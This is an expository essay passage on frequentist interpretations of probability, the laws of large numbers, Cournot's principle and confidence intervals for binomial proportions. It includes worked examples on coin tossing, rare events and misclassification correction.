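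The coin that lands heads nine times in ten is also still a problem. If those ten tosses are the whole class, a limit of one half is 0.4 away from the frequency, far outside any sensible tolerance. Steeger allows the description of the class to include the coin's symmetry and the way people toss it, as well as the tosses already made. For a coin that somebody tosses once and destroys, he appeals to what would have happened in a large but finite number of tosses. This claim is much more modest than the one hypothetical frequentism makes, but it is still about tosses that nobody made. The reason for believing it is the coin's physical make-up, which is also the starting point for those who think that probabilities are propensities.

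Hájek makes that complaint. He argues that a probability ought to explain why a long series comes out as it does, and that frequentism reverses the explanation by defining the probability by the series. Steeger answers that the approximate version has a narrower aim. It explains why frequencies that are roughly stable in some class of trials obey the rules of probability. It does not explain why they are stable, and Steeger does not claim that it does.

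## Why frequencies settle

The law of large numbers, a theorem of probability theory, seems to supply the explanation missing from Steeger's account. Jacob Bernoulli proved it in *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713, eight years after his death. According to *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023), he valued it more than he would have valued squaring the circle. Poisson later gave the theorem its name.

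The theorem concerns a series of independent trials in which an outcome has the same probability $p$ every time. For any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, the probability that the relative frequency $f_n$ differs from $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more approaches zero as the number of trials $n$ grows.

### A short proof

Bernoulli's long proof split the possible numbers of heads into blocks and compared them with a geometric series, as *In praise (and search) of J. V. Uspensky* (2022) explains. Textbooks now usually prove the result with an inequality that Irénée-Jules Bienaymé found and Pafnuty Chebyshev rediscovered. It is named after Chebyshev, although *The life, work and legacy of P. L. Chebyshev* (2021) notes that the editor Joseph Liouville printed Bienaymé's paper immediately before Chebyshev's.

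Write each toss as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so that $f_n$ is the average of $n$ such numbers. The average value of one toss is $p$. Its variance, the average squared distance from $p$, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

because heads, at distance $1-p$, has probability $p$, and tails, at distance $p$, has probability $1-p$. The variances of independent tosses add up, so the number of heads in $n$ tosses has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so $f_n$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$.

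Now let $q$ be the probability that $f_n$ misses $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. In those cases the squared gap is at least $\varepsilon^2$, and in all others it is at least 0, so the average squared gap is at least $q\varepsilon^2$. That average is the variance of $f_n$, and therefore

$$P\bigl(|f_n - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For any fixed $\varepsilon$ the right-hand side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, which proves the theorem.

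Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, separates this limit from the question of how many trials a given precision requires, which Bernoulli also tackled. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that the frequency misses 0.5 by 0.01 or more at $0.25/(10{,}000 \times 0.0001) = 0.25$, but the true probability is about 0.05. The inequality is loose because it uses only the variance. Using it to get the probability down to 0.05 would require 50,000 tosses, when about 10,000 are enough.

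Spanos (2013) gives a similar example in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, with 100 tosses and a margin of 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, another general bound, puts the probability of a deviation at least that large at no more than 0.271. Spanos gives the true value as 0.0455, but that is a bell-curve approximation. The exact value is 0.057, so the bound is nearly five times the actual probability.

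As *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) stresses, the theorem shows that the probability of $f_n$ differing from $p$ by more than a given amount approaches zero as $n$ grows. People often misread this to mean that the gap itself must close. A fair coin could land heads 10,000 times in a row without contradicting the theorem.

### The strong law

Bernoulli's theorem, now known as the weak law, applies to one value of $n$ at a time. It leaves open whether a particular series, once close to $p$, stays close. Similarly, a lamp might flicker on the $n$th evening with probability $1/n$, independently of other evenings. A flicker is very unlikely on any one evening far in the future. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, so with probability 1 the lamp flickers on infinitely many evenings.

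The strong law, which Émile Borel published for coin tossing in 1909, excludes this kind of behaviour for frequencies:

$$P\Bigl(\lim_{n\to\infty} f_n = p\Bigr) = 1.$$

By the strong law of large numbers, the fraction of heads in an endless series of tosses converges to $p$ with probability 1. Hypothetical frequentists need this result. Nobody could have stated the law in the nineteenth century, because it assigns a probability to a set of endless series, which requires measure theory, and measure theory did not yet exist.

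Spanos points out that the strong law gives no information about any finite number of tosses. A later result, the law of the iterated logarithm, describes how quickly the frequency settles. For a fair coin, the gap between $f_n$ and one half keeps returning to about $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/(2n)}$, both above and below one half, but exceeds that by any fixed percentage only finitely often. At 10,000 tosses the formula gives about 0.01. Ville's series break this law because the fraction of heads in them never falls below one half.

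### What the laws take for granted

Both laws, in the form above, assume that $p$ is the same in every trial. A coin that wears down as people toss it may have no single value for the fraction to approach.

They also assume independence. Suppose a coin's first toss is fair and every later toss repeats the first result. Each toss then has probability one half of landing heads, but the fraction of heads is always 0 or 1. The proof fails at the step that adds the variances of the tosses.

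The third assumption is a probability measure over whole series, a rule that gives a weight to every possible series of results. For a fair coin, the rule gives equal weight to all series of the same length, so the weak law can be proved by counting. Of the 16 possible series of four tosses, six contain exactly two heads. Of the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible series of 10,000 tosses, about 95 per cent have a fraction of heads between 0.49 and 0.51. For a coin with $p = 0.9$, the series of that length with about 90 per cent heads are a tiny minority but have nearly all the weight. The law is true under either weighting and gives no reason to prefer one, which was von Mises's complaint.

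The classical definition determines how to weight series of trials, as Galvan (2024) shows in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*. If one trial has $k$ equally possible results, then $n$ trials have $k^n$ equally possible series, and the rule for multiplying probabilities follows by counting. Kolmogorov's axioms do not imply that rule for repeated trials, so anyone who applies them to repeated coin tosses has to add it as an assumption.

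### The charge of circularity

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that frequentists reason in a circle if they use the strong law to explain why frequencies have limits and why those limits are the probabilities. The most anyone can prove is that the frequency converges "with probability 1", and that phrase relies on the concept frequentists are trying to define. The statistician Dennis Lindley made the same objection to the weak law in 1965. Under that law, a large gap between the frequency and the probability is unlikely but not impossible, and "unlikely" is a word about probability.

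The mathematician Alfréd Rényi denied that there was a vicious circle, because Bernoulli's law is a theorem about the mathematical concept of probability. He was right about the theorem, which holds for any quantity that obeys the axioms and the assumptions above, whatever that quantity measures. But the critics object to the frequency definition of probability. If the probability in "with probability 1" is itself a frequency, it refers to another endless series, which leads to the same regress as Pruss's reply to Hájek. If it is not a frequency, frequentism has left one kind of probability undefined.

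### Convergence as a fact of experience

Von Mises avoided the circle by assuming convergence on the basis of experience instead of deriving it from the theorem. Vervoort (2026) defends this position in *A unified interpretation of probability*, arguing that the stabilisation of frequencies is a scientific hypothesis as well confirmed as any other, and that experiments contradict mathematicians' worry that a frequency may fail to settle. Vervoort also removes the endless series from the definition. A frequency has stabilised at $P$ with precision $\delta$ if, from some number of trials onwards, it stays between $P-\delta$ and $P+\delta$. Experimenters can make $\delta$ as small as they need by running more trials.

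The hypothesis is hard to refute, however. Vervoort imagines a physicist who repeatedly measures a magnetic field at 0.5 tesla and then suddenly gets 0.7. The physicist would look for a change in the surroundings or a fault in the instrument rather than conclude that the field had no definite value. Vervoort recommends the same response when a frequency fails to settle. But if every failure counts as a sign that the conditions have changed, no series can count against the hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis has to reply that investigators can look for the change separately, and often do find the faulty instrument.

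How fast frequencies settle is a further problem. Vervoort puts the typical precision after $n$ trials at about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which agrees with the central limit theorem, the result behind the bell curve. But that theorem already presupposes probabilities. People could instead measure the speed by recording how far many series of each length stray, but they would then be relying on how often series stray, which is another frequency that has to be stable.

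Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities are degrees of belief, rejected von Mises's comparison with physics. He argued that predictions in other sciences are inexact because the theory fits the world imperfectly, whereas probability theory itself allows every possible frequency. So von Mises has to assume that the observed series will continue as it began. Scientists make similar assumptions about everything they measure, and this is a less serious problem than a circular definition.

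### Ruling out the very improbable

Bernoulli wanted to estimate unknown probabilities from observed frequencies, and to do that he needed to treat very probable results as true. He called something morally certain when its probability falls short of certainty by an amount too small to notice, and he thought it would be useful for an authority to fix the limit (passage translated in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, 2016). In 1843 Augustin Cournot related the idea to physical impossibility. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its point, but nobody will ever see it happen. Cournot held that it is impossible in the same way for the frequency in a long series to stray far from the probability.

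Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, credit Cournot with the claim that probability theory connects to the world only by ruling out events of very small probability. *Cournot's principle*, a name used since the Second World War, is that an event of very small probability, named in advance, will not happen in a single trial. Borel called it the only law of chance. He proposed neglecting probabilities below $10^{-6}$ on the human scale, $10^{-15}$ on the scale of the Earth and $10^{-50}$ on that of the cosmos.

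The principle turns Bernoulli's theorem into a prediction. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the fraction of heads differs from one half by 0.025 or more is about six in ten million, which is below Borel's human limit. Anyone who accepts that limit can therefore predict, without adding "probably", that the fraction will lie between 0.475 and 0.525. Kerrich's fraction, 0.5067, is within that range.

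A weaker form of the principle is that improbable events happen rarely in repeated trials. Together with Bernoulli's theorem, it implies only that frequencies are usually close to probabilities, where "usually" refers to frequency in another series of trials. The strong form stops this regress because it concerns a single trial.

Kolmogorov stated two rules in 1933. Suppose that an event has probability $P(A)$ under conditions that people can repeat without limit.

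- Rule A: if they repeat the conditions many times, they can be "practically certain" that the event's frequency will differ only slightly from $P(A)$.
- Rule B: if $P(A)$ is very small, they can be practically certain that the event will not happen on a single occasion.

Rule B is the strong form of Cournot's principle. Rule A would follow from it by Bernoulli's theorem if one treated the whole series of $n$ trials as a single large trial. Shafer and Vovk suggest that Kolmogorov may have kept the rules apart because this derivation needs the trials to be independent and the model to remain accurate for very long series. For example, the figure of six in ten million could be badly wrong if the tosses influenced one another even slightly.

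The German philosopher Johannes von Kries objected in 1886 that improbable events happen, and that a large deviation is only as unlikely as many other things. Kerrich's exact sequence of heads and tails had a probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$, and it occurred. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) observes that applying the principle to every sequence would rule out every possible history. One therefore has to name the event beforehand.

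The principle that events of very small probability won't happen can fail when applied to many events, even if each is named beforehand. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, each ticket's chance of winning is below Borel's limit, so the principle implies that each ticket will lose, yet one of them wins. Kolmogorov warned that practical certainty about each of many claims doesn't give practical certainty about all of them together. A user of the principle must therefore decide how many events to name as well as how small a probability to neglect. *External observer reflections on QBism* (2015) calls the choice of how small a probability to neglect a subjective element.

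The principle also justifies using frequency to measure probability, but no longer to define it. The mathematician Paul Lévy, who relied on the principle, thought of a probability as a physical constant, like a length or a weight, that people measure by counting. De Finetti thought the principle was a tautology, since calling an event very improbable already means that one doesn't expect it.

Galvan tries to bring frequency back by defining practical certainty through counting. An event is practically certain if it occurs in nearly every trial of a long sequence. A probability measure governs an experiment if every event to which it gives a probability close to 1 is practically certain, both for single trials and for series of any length. Galvan proves that at most one measure can govern an experiment. Suppose two measures did, one giving heads a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.6. For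 long enough series, "the fraction is near 0.5" and "the fraction is near 0.6" would both be practically certain. But both can't be true of the same series, so they can't both occur nearly every time. The proof does not show that any measure governs a given experiment. Galvan also admits that the counting procedure may sometimes give the wrong answer, and that the word "sometimes" brings back the old difficulty on a smaller scale.

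A betting version does not need the measure over whole series. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) describes a game in which a forecaster announces a price before each observation and a sceptic bets for or against at that price. If the price for heads is always $p$, a sceptic who starts with one unit of money has a strategy that never leads to debt and brings unlimited wealth unless the fraction of heads converges to $p$. The strategy descends from Ville's martingales. We must still assume that nobody gets infinitely rich in this way to conclude that the fraction will converge, and this assumption is Cournot's principle stated in terms of money.

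### Probability inside a tested model

Spanos treats probability as part of a statistical model, a set of assumptions about how the data arise that is precise enough to simulate on a computer. For a coin, the assumptions are that each toss has two outcomes, that the probability of heads stays the same, and that the tosses are independent. Kolmogorov's axioms define probability within the model. The strong law of large numbers then guarantees that the frequency of heads settles, and Spanos identifies the probability of heads with the limit of that frequency.

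Testing connects the model to a real coin. Spanos treats the record of tosses as a "truly typical" product of the model and checks whether it looks like one. A runs test, for instance, counts the unbroken stretches of heads or tails. Kerrich's record has 5,067 heads and 4,933 tails. With those totals, independent tosses should give about 5,000 stretches, whereas strict alternation would give nearly 10,000. The test can detect the kind of excess alternation found in the Monaco roulette results.

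Spanos answers the charge of circularity as Rényi did, by arguing that the exceptions to the strong law form a set of measure zero, a mathematical notion that does not depend on frequency. The account also does not need an endless series, because the "long run" means only that the mechanism is repeatable in principle, and a computer can generate 10,000 artificial samples almost at once. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had objected that the strong law explains nothing until someone gives its probabilities an empirical meaning. Spanos replies that the tests provide one.

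But the tests rely on small probabilities. A runs test at the 5 per cent level rejects a correct model one time in twenty. An investigator who rejects the model is assuming that this improbable result has not just happened, and Shafer and Vovk note that the strong form of Cournot's principle directly justifies this. Passing a test proves less than failing one. If each toss began with the side on which the last one landed, the same-side tendency that Bartoš and colleagues found would reduce the expected number of runs in 10,000 tosses by about 80, and a runs test at the 5 per cent level would miss that more than half the time.

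Spanos also appeals to a notion of typicality that seems not to depend on probability. A sequence is incompressible if no computer program much shorter than the sequence can print it. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten binary digits, so nearly all are close to incompressible, and these pass the usual tests for a fair coin. This works because counting all sequences equally amounts to assuming $p = 0.5$. A typical record from a coin with $p = 0.9$ can be compressed to less than half its length, so calling it typical requires using the value 0.9.

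### Almost all initial conditions

Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, looks for the missing notion in physics. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, as Newton's are. Then the way a hand throws a coin determines how it lands, and the initial state of the universe determined how the hand would throw it. Each possible initial state therefore leads to exactly one series of heads and tails. *Typicality in the foundations of statistical physics and Born's rule* (2019) describes this as a function from initial states to series.

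A feature is *typical* if it holds for almost all initial states. The idea comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of why a shattered vase never reassembles itself. Its particles could move in a way that reassembled it, but almost all the arrangements that look like a broken vase lead to a vase that stays broken.

In Hubert's *typicality frequentism*, an outcome has probability $p$ if people could in principle repeat the process without end, the trials are uncorrelated (a weaker condition than independence), and the frequency typically approaches $p$. In symbols, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

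$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \lambda\bigl(|f_n(x) - p| < \varepsilon\bigr) = 1,$$

where $x$ is the initial state of the universe and $\lambda$ measures the size of sets of initial states. This is Bernoulli's theorem with $\lambda$ in place of the probability. The difference lies in what $\lambda$ means. It serves only to separate sets that contain nearly everything from sets that contain nearly nothing, and Hubert quotes the physicist Sheldon Goldstein's view that the difference between a measure of 1/2 and one of 3/4 has no significance. The one half in "the probability of heads is one half" comes from the frequency within each typical series. The definition is therefore not circular in the way that Lindley described.

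It also answers Hájek's objection that there is no fact about how an unmade toss would have landed. Under deterministic laws there is such a fact, though perhaps nobody could work it out.

Hubert still has to assume determinism, although he hopes to extend the account to theories with chance. He also has to choose the measure $\lambda$, because there are infinitely many initial states, so "almost all" cannot be settled by counting and depends on how one measures them. Hubert points out that a large family of measures agree on which sets have size zero, which helps with endless series. For 10,000 tosses, however, the exceptional states have a small but positive size, and a measure from the same family could concentrate on them. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) therefore requires a "suitable" measure, one that is uniform, not contrived, and unchanged as the system evolves.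 The last requirement is physical and narrows the choice considerably, but "not contrived" is a matter of judgement.

Finally, Hubert must assume that our universe is one of the typical ones. Some initial states lead to coins that land heads 95 per cent of the time for ever, and no law excludes them. At one point he describes the members of the sets that $\lambda$ measures as intrinsically "equally likely", which brings back the notion he set out to replace. Without that phrase, the step from "almost all universes" to "ours" applies Cournot's principle again, to a trial that nobody can repeat. Boltzmann's own explanation makes this step harder to justify, because it requires the universe to have begun in a state of very low entropy. Such states are highly ordered and make up a minute fraction of all the possible ones. Hubert therefore measures only the states that share that beginning. Physicists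 have good evidence for such a beginning, but it also means that something atypical did happen.

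## Measuring a probability from a finite number of trials

Anyone who estimates a probability by counting needs to know how far off the estimate is likely to be. Even if every trial has the same probability $p$, no trial influences another, and every result is recorded correctly, the frequency $f_n$ can differ from $p$ by chance. This difference is the *sampling error*. For example, if two people each toss the same fair coin 10,000 times under these conditions, there is a more than 99% chance that their fractions of heads will differ.

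### The standard error

The number of heads in $n$ tosses has variance $np(1-p)$, the quantity that appears in the proof of the weak law of large numbers. Its square root measures how far the number of heads typically strays from $np$, the number expected. Dividing by $n$ turns this into the typical distance between the fraction of heads and $p$, which statisticians call the *standard error*:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

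As $n$ grows, the typical surplus or shortage of heads grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the typical error in the fraction of heads shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the typical surplus or shortage is 50 heads, so Kerrich's surplus of 67 was not unusual.

In a long series the fraction follows a bell curve around $p$. It lies within one standard error of $p$ about 68 per cent of the time and within 1.96 standard errors about 95 per cent of the time. For $p = 0.5$:

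| Tosses | Typical surplus or shortage of heads | Standard error of the fraction | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | ±0.098 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 | ±0.0098 |
| 350,757 | 296 | 0.00084 | ±0.0017 |

Because $n$ is under a square root, four times as many trials only halve the error. Going from 10,000 tosses to 40,000 reduces the standard error from 0.005 to 0.0025, and one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many tosses. To find how many tosses give a margin of ±0.01 at 95 per cent, set the margin equal to 0.01 and solve for $n$:

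$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.01^2} \approx 9{,}604.$$

Kerrich's 10,000 tosses were just enough for a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence. A margin of ±0.001 would take about 960,000 tosses, far more than the 350,757 that Bartoš and colleagues collected. The same margin takes fewer trials when $p$ is not 0.5, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5.

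In practice nobody knows $p$, so people put the observed fraction into the formula instead. For Kerrich's coin this gives 0.5067 ± 0.0098, or 0.497 to 0.516. That range includes both 0.50 and 0.51.

### What the 95 per cent refers to

The range from 0.497 to 0.516 is a 95 per cent *confidence interval*. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who worked out the theory in the 1930s, defined this as an interval produced by a procedure that, over repeated samples, gives intervals containing the true value 95 per cent of the time, whatever the true value is. This doesn't mean that $p$ has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 0.497 and 0.516. Neyman asked whether, once a sample has been drawn, the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying between the two calculated limits, and answered "obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence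 in confidence intervals*).

If many people each tossed Kerrich's coin 10,000 times and calculated a 95 per cent interval, the intervals would differ, and about 19 in 20 would contain $p$. The 95 per cent is the frequency of intervals that contain $p$ over the whole series. Kerrich's own interval either contains $p$ or does not, and a strict frequentist cannot say that it has a 95 per cent probability of containing $p$, for the same reason that they cannot give a probability to one election.

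Someone who knows only that an interval came from a procedure with a 95 per cent success rate can reasonably be 95 per cent confident in it, but people usually know more once they have seen the data. Morey and colleagues imagine an absurd procedure for estimating the average of a continuous quantity from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the interval is the whole number line, and otherwise it is empty. This is a valid 50 per cent confidence procedure, since the interval contains the average exactly half the time. But anyone who has seen the interval can tell whether it contains the average, and so would not be 50 per cent confident in it.

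Calculating the probability that one particular interval contains $p$ requires a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each value of $p$ was before the data were collected. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes this point and adds that even the 95 per cent success rate holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. With Kerrich's 10,000 tosses, someone who began by treating all values of $p$ as equally plausible would be 95 per cent sure that $p$ lies in practically the same range, 0.497 to 0.516. Someone who already knew that most coins are very nearly fair would settle on a narrower range, closer to one half.

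The statistician Arthur Bowley saw the difficulty as soon as Neyman presented the theory, and wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He wanted the chance that the true value lay within the limits, and thought this required judging beforehand how likely the various values were. Neyman instead wanted a rule of conduct under which someone who calculates the interval and acts as if $p$ lies inside it will be wrong one time in twenty in the long run. This aim is coherent, and useful for somebody who calculates many intervals, but it is not what most readers want from an interval.

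Researchers still disagree about how to interpret confidence intervals. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a reply to the psychologists Miller and Ulrich, accepts their point that much of the confusion comes from the everyday meanings of "probability" and "confidence". But it argues that if all we know is that a 95 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability that the true mean lies in it is not 95 per cent under any common definition of probability. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that misreadings are common in every group studied, including people with long experience.

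### Three ways to calculate the interval

The usual formula gives the *Wald interval*, which takes its name from Abraham Wald, the same statistician who showed that collectives exist:

$$f_n \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f_n(1-f_n)}{n}}.$$

Its weakness is that it calculates the standard error from the observed fraction. When that fraction is far from $p$, the standard error is wrong, and in short series the mistake can be large.

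Edwin Wilson avoided this in 1927. For each candidate value of $p$, he used the standard error that a coin with that $p$ would have. The *Wilson interval* contains every $p$ that satisfies

$$|f_n - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $z = 1.96$ they are

$$\frac{f_n + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{f_n(1-f_n)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

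The middle of this interval is the fraction of successes after adding $z^2/2$, or about two, successes and the same number of failures to the record. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull later proposed a simpler version for teaching, which adds two successes and two failures and then uses the Wald formula.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* (1934) uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. If heads came up $k$ times, the upper end is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer heads is 2.5 per cent, and the lower end is the value at which the probability of $k$ or more heads is 2.5 per cent.

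With Kerrich's 10,000 tosses the three methods agree to within about 0.0001. They disagree a good deal about a coin that lands heads nine times in ten:

| Method | 95% interval for 9 heads in 10 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0.714 to 1.086 |
| Wilson | 0.596 to 0.982 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.555 to 0.997 |

The Wald interval extends above 1, the largest possible probability. None of the three intervals contains one half, so all three exclude the true probability when a fair coin lands heads exactly nine times in ten, which happens in about one of every hundred runs of ten tosses.

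The important property of each method is its *coverage*, the long-run fraction of repetitions in which the interval contains $p$. For a 95 per cent interval, this should be 0.95. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates the exact coverage of the Wald interval and finds that it varies erratically with the number of trials. For a fair coin, coverage is 0.951 with 17 tosses, 0.904 with 18, and 0.919 with 40.

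The jumps occur because the number of heads has to be a whole number. With five heads in 17 tosses, the Wald interval reaches up to 0.511 and so contains one half. With five heads in 18 tosses, it reaches only 0.485. The extra toss therefore means that the interval no longer contains one half when there are five heads or five tails, and these results are common enough to reduce the coverage by almost five percentage points. Small changes in $p$ have similar effects. With 100 trials, coverage is 0.952 if $p$ is 0.106 and 0.911 if $p$ is 0.107.

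Textbooks usually attach a condition to the Wald interval, such as that $np$ and $n(1-p)$ be at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues examined the conditions in eleven popular texts and found them of little use. Forty tosses of a fair coin have $np = 20$, which easily meets the condition, but the coverage of the 95 per cent interval is only 0.919. The 99 per cent Wald interval is worse. With 20 trials, its coverage never reaches 0.99 for any value of $p$ and averages 0.883.

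The Wilson interval's coverage also fluctuates, but it stays much closer to 0.95. It is poor when $p$ is so small that events hardly ever occur. If $p$ is about $0.177/n$, a single event puts the lower end of the interval above $p$. At least one event occurs in about 16 per cent of series, so coverage falls to about 0.84. The Clopper–Pearson interval keeps its coverage at or above 0.95 by being wider than necessary for most values of $p$, and Brown and colleagues called it "wastefully conservative".

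Several statisticians who commented on the article disagreed. George Casella thought that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%", and Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta asked who would prefer a fortune teller who is right less often than claimed to one who is right more often. They also pointed out that a computer can find guaranteed intervals shorter than Clopper and Pearson's. Brown and colleagues replied that these were still up to about 10 per cent longer than the ones they recommended, and that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a strict guarantee is rarely worth much. Their argument is strong for surveys and clinical data but weaker for coins and dice, where, as they conceded, the model can hold with very high precision.

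Nobody disputed the case against the Wald interval, and later writers have mostly agreed. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that statisticians often recommend the Wilson interval for general use. Chance's *Confidence Interval for a Binomial p* (2024) recommends it for students, but reports that some colleagues still defend the Wald interval for large samples. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) prefers a simplified version of the Wilson interval, with four added observations, to both the Wilson and Wald intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) rejects only the Wald interval and treats the choice among the others as a matter of taste. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for most purposes, and Clopper–Pearson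 or a related, shorter interval suits cases where coverage below 95 per cent would do real harm.

### Rare outcomes

A margin of ±0.01 is good for a coin but useless for an event that happens once in a thousand trials. For rare outcomes the useful figure is the error relative to $p$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Here $np$ is the expected number of events, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many events occur, not on how many trials it took to get them. If $p = 0.001$, then 10,000 trials yield about ten events, and the relative error is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about a third. A relative error of a tenth takes 100 events, and so about 100,000 trials. A factory that aims for 3.4 defects per million parts must inspect about three million parts to measure its defect rate to within a third.

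*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) shows that planning with a fixed margin can work badly when the event is rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent and the investigator asks for a margin of ±0.04. The standard formula prescribes 24 trials. In 79 per cent of such series no event occurs, so the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true rate. Its coverage is therefore only 21 per cent. McGrath and Burke recommend a 95 per cent margin of between a tenth and a half of $p$ itself. A margin of half of $p$ takes about 15 expected events, and from there on the common intervals all have similar coverage. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees its coverage, but for a margin of 0.4 times $p$ it needs about 40 per cent more trials than the others.

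The whole-number jumps persist with rare outcomes and can appear after hundreds of trials. Brown and colleagues found that with $p = 0.005$ the Wald interval's coverage rises steadily to 0.945 at 591 trials, then drops to 0.792 at 592. When a series contains exactly one event, the interval's upper end just reaches 0.005 at 591 trials but falls just short of it at 592, and about 15 per cent of series contain exactly one event.

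When no event has occurred, the observed frequency is 0 and so is its estimated standard error, but the probability need not be 0. The chance of seeing no events in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that would produce an empty record as often as one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

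If *n* trials produce no events, the *rule of three* gives 3/*n* as an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the event's probability. After 300 trials with no events, the limit is 1 per cent. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 0.994 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce no events in 300 trials only 4.9 per cent of the time. Both limits are one-sided, with the whole 5 per cent error allowed at the upper end. An ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5 per cent at each end, so its upper limit is a little higher, at 1.2 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

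The rule gives an upper limit, and it can mislead people who use it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old risk, though there is no evidence that the new agent is worse. Starting from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, Winkler and colleagues calculate a 95 per cent chance that the new risk is below 0.11 per cent. That answer is more useful, but it depends heavily on the prior, because 167 patients without a reaction are weak evidence about a risk this small. The priors that Bayesians use to represent ignorance give very different limits, so they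 do not resolve the problem either.

Smith worked on the problem partly because his newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. If the false-positive rate were zero, as observed, Casey would certainly have had it. With the upper limit from the rule of three, about 0.023 per cent, the probability falls below 2 per cent. Winkler and colleagues put it at about 5 per cent, using their best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000. The upper limit is a cautious estimate of the test's error rate, but using it can understate the probability that the child is ill.

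### Wrongly recorded outcomes

False positives do a different kind of damage when the aim is to measure how common something is. Suppose an event has true rate $p$, and whoever or whatever records the trials detects it with probability $s$ when it happens and reports it with probability $e$ when it does not. The recorded events consist of the real ones that were detected and the false alarms among the rest, so the recorded frequency tends to

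$$r = ps + (1-p)e.$$

Suppose an event has probability $p = 0.001$, and the recorder never misses it but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the trials where it doesn't occur. The recorded rate is then $r = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01 = 0.01099$, or about 1.1 per cent, which is about eleven times the true rate. About ten of every eleven recorded events are false alarms.

More trials do not reduce the difference between $r$ and $p$. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.3 per cent after 10,000 trials and from 1.08 to 1.12 per cent after a million, but it narrows around $r$. The standard error measures only chance variation around $r$, so a small standard error does not show that $r$ is close to $p$.

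The same mistakes matter far less for a coin. If an observer misreads 1 per cent of heads as tails and 1 per cent of tails as heads, a fair coin's recorded frequency of heads is still one half, and a coin with $p = 0.508$ has a recorded frequency of 0.5078. Misrecording does the most harm when the event is rare, because almost every trial is then a chance for a false alarm.

If $s$ and $e$ are known, the equation for $r$ can be solved for $p$:

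$$p = \frac{r - e}{s - e}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the example, the correction gives $(0.01099 - 0.01)/(1 - 0.01) = 0.001$, the true rate.

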